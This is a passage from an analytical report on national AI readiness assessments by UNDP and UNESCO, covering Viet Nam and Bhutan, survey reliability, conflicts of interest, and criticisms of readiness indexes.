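Wasif found that the draft acknowledged many of the gaps identified in the readiness report but didn't make clear how it related to the report's recommendations. The draft mentioned AI in Bangla, for example, without a plan for developing it. It also assigned coordination to a national data agency that was not yet operating. SOAS, a London university where one of the drafters studied, later said the policy was published in 2026, but it is unclear whether the government that took over after the February election has adopted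 it.

### Viet Nam

UNDP published its AILA for Viet Nam, made with the Institute for Policy Studies and Media Development (IPS), in April 2025. UNESCO's assessment started in August 2024 and resulted in a report in October 2025. The Ministry of Science and Technology led the assessment, with technical help from UNESCO and funding from the European Union. Trịnh, an official at the ministry, says more than 100 stakeholders took part and the method combined policy documents, statistics and expert interviews.

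#### The 87% figure

UNDP and IPS held a seminar in Hanoi on 18 March 2025, three weeks before UNDP posted the AILA. VietnamPlus' *Report flags gaps in Vietnam’s AI push in public sector* reported from the seminar that 87% of public-sector projects involving AI "remain dormant". Readers could easily take this figure as a finding of the assessment because the seminar had "AILA" in its title.

The figure almost certainly comes from another document. VietnamPlus attributes it to a UNDP-funded report that IPS compiled from more than 30 interviews with government agencies, AI businesses and experts. That description fits IPS's *A Quick Review of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Government Agencies in Vietnam* (2025), a study from 2024 of how government agencies were using AI. UNDP (2025) posted the Vietnamese version of this review as a separate document ten days after the AILA.

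It is less clear what the 87% measures. VietnamPlus does not give the number of projects or define "dormant", which could mean abandoned, paused or never started. Thirty interviews are also unlikely to have produced a percentage for all public-sector projects, though IPS also used research materials and official reports and may have taken the figure from one of them. It is reasonable to conclude that many projects had stalled, but the figure does not establish a national failure rate.

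The two pieces of work are hard to separate completely. In its account of the seminar, UNDP's *Viet Nam Accelerates AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2025) presents the findings under the AILA name. It reports that agencies share little data, lack money and clear rules, and depend heavily on private companies because they employ few AI experts. The seminar's practical advice was that agencies should begin with a specific problem, test a solution on a small scale and expand it only if it works. Building narrow systems on data they already have would cost less and bring quicker results than developing a large language model.

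#### The two assessments side by side

The table compares what UNDP has published about the AILA with how Trịnh and Truong (2025, *Viet Nam shapes AI ethics in line with UNESCO standards*) describe UNESCO's report. It leaves out the seminar.

| Subject | UNDP's AILA | UNESCO's RAM |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy | Lists a national AI strategy among the actions to take | Update the existing strategy to include ethics, by 2026 |
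| Data | Limited access | Problems with sharing data and connecting systems |
| Ethics and law | Weak safeguards; develop ethical frameworks | Principles scattered across laws, with weak enforcement; create a national AI ethics committee |
| Coordination | Strong political will | No central body for AI, so implementation is fragmented |
| Skills | Develop digital skills | Only 5,000 to 7,000 highly qualified engineers; teach AI ethics in schools and to civil servants |
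| Money | Officials and companies struggle to fund research and use | Support AI start-ups, with ethics built in |
| Infrastructure | Nearly universal 4G coverage | Build large data centres, by 2030 |
| Inclusion | Inclusive investment in AI for the public good | Little part for disabled people and ethnic minorities in designing AI; almost no data in minority languages |
| Environment | Not prominent | No assessment of AI's energy use or electronic waste |

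The entry on strategy is odd, because Viet Nam already had an AI strategy running to 2030, and UNDP staff had written about it the previous November. The recommendation may have been for a new or revised strategy, which would make it similar to UNESCO's recommendation.

UNDP's assessors learned more about funding than UNESCO's team did. In an early account of the results in *AI for Public Good*, Nguyen and Nyoni (2024) wrote that officials and companies had trouble paying for AI research and projects. Vietnamese investors preferred AI products for consumers, which left less money for start-ups selling to businesses and for work on problems such as healthcare and public safety. UNESCO's team also recommended support for start-ups, but the RAM's questions on investment are mostly about totals, such as companies' spending on research. Interviews can show which kinds of project go without funding,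 which totals cannot.

UNESCO's team found more about who was left out of AI development and about its side effects. It found a shortage of minority-language data and a lack of environmental assessments, both of which it had to look for because the RAM includes questions on them. Both assessments may well cover more than these accounts show, but the differences are roughly what one would expect from the two methods.

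The two assessments also agree that Viet Nam needs better data, more skills and stronger ethical rules, and neither team thought the country lacked enthusiasm for AI. This agreement is fairly good evidence that the gaps were real, although both teams probably interviewed some of the same people.

UNESCO's recommendations are easier to follow up. Trịnh reproduces all 21 with their dates and priorities, so anyone can check in 2027 whether the ethics committee exists. The priorities are less useful than the dates, because 14 are "high" and the other seven are "medium". Pilot projects for AI in culture rank above ethical rules for government purchases of AI, which is hard to understand when agencies already use facial recognition for public security.

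The ministry's leadership gave UNESCO's report another advantage, since the ministry can act on at least some of the recommendations itself, but it also meant that the ministry helped to assess its own policies. Trịnh says the process led officials to see AI as a matter of public policy rather than a technical tool, but offers no evidence beyond their participation. Trịnh also warns that the assessment could become a one-off exercise, and proposes repeating it every three to five years.

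## How far can the results be trusted?

UNDP's findings on simple facts are more reliable than its scores and generalizations. Bhutan's lack of undergraduate degrees in AI, for example, is easy to check, and one well-informed person could have told the assessors about it. A score of 3.0 out of 5, or a statement about how officials in general work, needs much more evidence.

### Small, invited samples

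Bhutan offers the best test of UNDP's survey because a much larger survey followed it. In 2025 the Royal Civil Service Commission and GovTech Agency asked civil servants in professional and managerial posts about AI and received 2,757 responses, compared with a little over 30 for UNDP.

| What civil servants reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Use AI at work frequently | 27.1% |
| Use AI at work occasionally | 40.6% |
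| Have had no AI training | 88.2% |
| Have worked on an AI project | 3.7% |
| Know of the government's guideline on generative AI | 26.7% |
| Rate their own understanding of AI as intermediate | 51.7% |
| Are familiar or very familiar with AI ethics | 15.3% |

UNDP surveyed officials who attended a workshop on AI, and they probably knew more about the subject than their colleagues. Even if UNDP had picked 30 officials at random, the margin of error for a result near 50% would have been about 18 percentage points either way, compared with 2 points for a sample of 2,757 people. There would also have been roughly a one-in-three chance that none of the 30 had ever worked on an AI project.

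The larger survey showed how far AI had already spread through the civil service and how little guidance had reached the people using it. Of the 736 respondents who knew about the guideline, fewer than one in five had read it in detail, which is about 140 people, or 5% of all respondents. A workshop that confirmed the guideline existed would not have shown how few people had read it.

UNDP's assessors named limited funding as one of Bhutan's main gaps, but in the survey, budgets made up only 11% of the barriers to AI that civil servants chose, behind a lack of training (21%) and a lack of awareness (17%). Both may be right, since someone who uses ChatGPT to draft a letter needs little money, while some of the agencies and companies UNDP interviewed wanted to try out whole systems.

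The larger sample may still be biased. The commission gives no response rate, and people interested in AI were probably more likely to answer. Respondents also rated their own skills, and it is hard to believe that over half were at an intermediate level when so few had any training. The report also shows signs of haste. It gives the number of agencies as both 54 and 57, and its text lists content creation as a main use of AI, although its chart puts education and research first.

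The results are also easy to overstate. In the survey of Bhutan's civil service, 67.7% of respondents use AI tools, whether or not they had training, but Asia News Network's *AI skills gap in Bhutan’s civil service shows urgent training need* (2025) reports this as the share who use them without any formal instruction. Since 88.2% of respondents had no training, the share of untrained users could be as low as 55.9%.

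The survey samples were small, but UNDP never relied on the survey alone. Its teams also held interviews, and UNDP now uses global indicators as well. These other sources give good support to findings about laws, degrees or data centres, but weaker support to claims about what most officials do or know, which only a broad survey can settle.

### Officials rating their own government

Officials have reasons to overstate or understate their country's readiness. A ministry may want to look modern, or it may want a UN report that supports its request for money. UNDP has interests too, since it needs good relations with the government and treats the assessment as an entry point to further support.

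UNDP was not a neutral assessor in Mongolia or Viet Nam because it was also supporting work in the field it was assessing, though it is open about this. In February 2025, while its assessment of Mongolia was still under way, UNDP helped to organise the conference at which the digital minister presented the first draft of the national strategy (UNDP 2025). UNDP's representative in the country said the agency was proud to support that strategy. In Viet Nam, UNDP was developing a chatbot to guide citizens through 15 administrative procedures while it assessed AI in the public sector (Nguyen and Nyoni 2024).

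UNDP presents the assessment as a way to start a national dialogue and help states build their own strategies without imposing a single model, not as an audit. It says it conducted Mongolia's assessment jointly with the government. This is reasonable, because officials who help diagnose a problem may be more willing to fix it, and an outside auditor might never get the interviews.

It is a problem when someone cites the result as if an auditor had produced it. UNDP somewhat encourages this by promising that the assessment "reinforces institutional credibility" and builds public confidence. The four testimonials on the same web page are weak support for that promise. Three come from UNDP's own people, and the fourth is from Sri Lanka's minister, who was predicting what the assessment would do.

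Still, the published findings are unflattering, especially those on ethics in Montenegro. If UNDP's interests affected the results, they more likely affected the recommendations. UNDP recommended a national AI strategy for both Bhutan and Viet Nam, although Viet Nam already had one, and UNDP offers help with strategies.

Outside evidence is the best check on UNDP's results. In Viet Nam, UNESCO's team found many of the same gaps that UNDP did. In Bhutan, the civil service survey supports UNDP's finding on skills, although the GovTech Agency worked on both the survey and the UNDP assessment.

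### Why the scores do not make a ranking

Countries with very different problems can have the same national score. In its assessment of Montenegro, UNDP gave the government 3.2 as an enabler of AI, 2.4 as a user and 1.4 for ethics, an average of about 2.3. A country with the first and last scores reversed would have the same average, but it would need cables and engineers, while Montenegro needs ways for people to challenge an algorithm's decision.

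Comparing scores from different years is even riskier. UNDP has changed the pillars, and possibly the scale, since the first assessments. The tool is also modular, so assessors may have covered different topics in different countries. Mongolia's 3.0 and Guatemala's 2.0 therefore do not show that Mongolia is a full phase ahead. For the same reasons, a country would have to repeat the same version of the assessment to measure its own progress.

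Oxford Insights, by contrast, designed its Government AI Readiness Index to rank countries. UNDP reported in February 2025 that Mongolia ranked 98th, and Nguyen and Nyoni reported in November 2024 that Viet Nam ranked 59th, behind Singapore and Thailand. Neither source said which edition of the index it used, so even these two ranks may not be directly comparable.

A country can improve and still fall in a ranking if others improve more, whereas UNDP's phases describe the country itself. But comparing a country's ranks on several indexes can show differences that a single score doesn't. When Mongolia ranked 98th for AI readiness, it ranked 46th on the E-Government Development Index, a UN ranking of digital government. That gap is consistent with the findings of UNDP's assessors, who found a good platform for online services but much weaker foundations for AI.

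Nguyen and Nyoni reasonably asked what Viet Nam's rank meant. Viet Nam scored well on the index's measure of government vision, and a government can raise that score by publishing a strategy. Sri Lanka rose ten places in the 2023 edition mainly because its government said it was writing one.

### Do readiness indexes reward the wrong things?

In *Are we ready for AI?*, the economist Levy Yeyati (2025) argues that AI readiness indexes give governments credit for formal strategies and patents but don't count useful AI in informal businesses or on cheap phones. Levy Yeyati also found that the indexes disagree. Countries' scores on five major indexes had an average correlation of 0.47, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Adding two newer indexes lowered the average to 0.33.

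These averages probably make the disagreement look worse than it is. Some of the indexes measure different things on purpose, and one covers only 36 countries. The Oxford Insights index and the International Monetary Fund's index of AI preparedness, which both give weight to public institutions, have a correlation of 0.93. But even the indexes' separate measures of innovation and research have an average correlation of only 0.58, so differences in purpose don't fully explain the disagreement.

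Levy Yeyati's larger worry is that governments "invest for the index". Saudi Arabia, for example, set an official goal of ranking among the world's top 15 countries in AI. Several Latin American governments have published AI strategies, often in English, with almost no money to carry them out. Levy Yeyati says the evidence that they did so for the sake of rankings is anecdotal.

The paper's main targets are global rankings, but its five criticisms are a useful test of UNDP's tool.

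| Criticism of the indexes | Does it apply to UNDP's tool? |
|---|---|
| They disagree about what readiness means | Yes. UNDP defines readiness in terms of government but scores much of the wider economy |
| They miss informal innovation and work not published in English | Less. Local interviews can pick these up, although global indicators may bring the gaps back in |
| They lag behind the technology | Yes, and perhaps more so, since UNDP does not update its assessments every year |
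| They use the same yardstick everywhere | Partly. The recommendations vary by country, but the five phases do not |
| They tempt governments to chase a score | Less, because UNDP publishes no league table |

Patents hardly feature in UNDP's published findings, so the complaint about them mostly doesn't apply. The complaint about strategies does apply, since Montenegro's lack of one counted against it. But the assessors there also noticed that data policies were better on paper than in practice, which a count of documents would not have shown.

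A government can pursue a score even without a ranking of countries. One of the 2029 targets of Bhutan's GovTech Agency is level 4 on Gartner's AI maturity scale, with a "Capability Assessment Report" as the evidence. Another is for medical staff to treat every patient through the electronic patient record system. The second target is harder to meet without real improvement, because the system has to work and staff have to use it. It is also closer to what Levy Yeyati wants governments to measure.

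Levy Yeyati proposes a voluntary "adaptive" index that would let each country choose modules to suit its priorities and would produce no ranking. UNDP's tool already looks a lot like this. The main difference is that Levy Yeyati would track each country's progress over time and measure how much AI is in use, such as the share of public services that rely on it. UNDP has published little data on progress or use for Asia and the Pacific.

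### Officials adopt AI before the rules arrive

An assessment describes a country at one moment, and officials use AI without waiting for its recommendations. In Bhutan's civil service survey, 95% of respondents had used AI at work at least rarely, but 73% did not know that the government had a guideline for it. Use is also growing worldwide. UNDP's *Seeing Around the Bend* puts the share of working-age people who use generative AI at 17.8% in early 2026, up from 16.3% in the second half of 2025.

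Officials may not know that they are using AI. UNDP's *Where the AI arc bends* (2026) explains that AI often comes inside software that public bodies already have, such as systems for processing benefits, and nobody recognises it as AI. If a supplier added an automatic risk score to a ministry's benefits software, an official there could honestly say in a survey that the ministry has no AI projects.

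UNDP's *Small States, Big Signals* (2026), which draws on work with eleven countries and territories, similarly concludes that many of the most important decisions about AI are made in procurement offices, supplier contracts and software updates rather than in national policy. Assessors who concentrate on strategies and laws will miss many of these decisions.

*Reading AI Readiness Backwards*, UNDP's July 2026 review of its own work, looks for patterns that recurred across 26 assessments completed between 2024 and 2026. It does not rank the countries or combine their scores, and it warns that the countries are not a representative sample. This caution is right because the tool has changed so much and because the countries assessed depended on which governments asked.

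The main pattern is that AI enters government by several routes at once, including purchases, suppliers' platforms, infrastructure choices and sector programmes. It often arrives before anyone has the authority or skills to manage it. On this view, unmanaged adoption is a greater danger than a lack of adoption.

UNDP concludes that readiness should now serve as a diagnostic tool. Assessors would look for the conditions holding a country back and dependencies that could limit its choices later. They would ask which systems a ministry has bought, who can overrule those systems, and whether the ministry could change supplier without losing its data. The answers would be more useful to an official than the country's phase on a five-step scale.

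UNDP's summary of the review gives no examples from Asia and the Pacific, but the argument fits the region well. In Bhutan, where most of the surveyed officials already use AI, officials need training and guidance more than encouragement. Vietnamese agencies rely on private companies, the kind of dependency UNDP has in mind. Sri Lanka may not be among the 26, since its assessment began in 2023.

One weakness of the argument is that UNDP designed the earlier assessments to measure preparation, not to inventory the AI that governments had already bought, so their information about contracts and suppliers probably depends on what came up in interviews. UNDP also does not break its findings down by country, so outsiders cannot easily check how many of the 26 fit each pattern.

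Some findings go out of date faster than others. A shortage of university courses or unreliable rural electricity will usually last for years, so it would be reasonable to reassess those every three to five years, as Trịnh proposed for Viet Nam's UNESCO assessment. That interval is much too long for tracking which AI tools officials use, and a ministry would do better to keep its own list of systems and update it whenever it signs or renews a contract.
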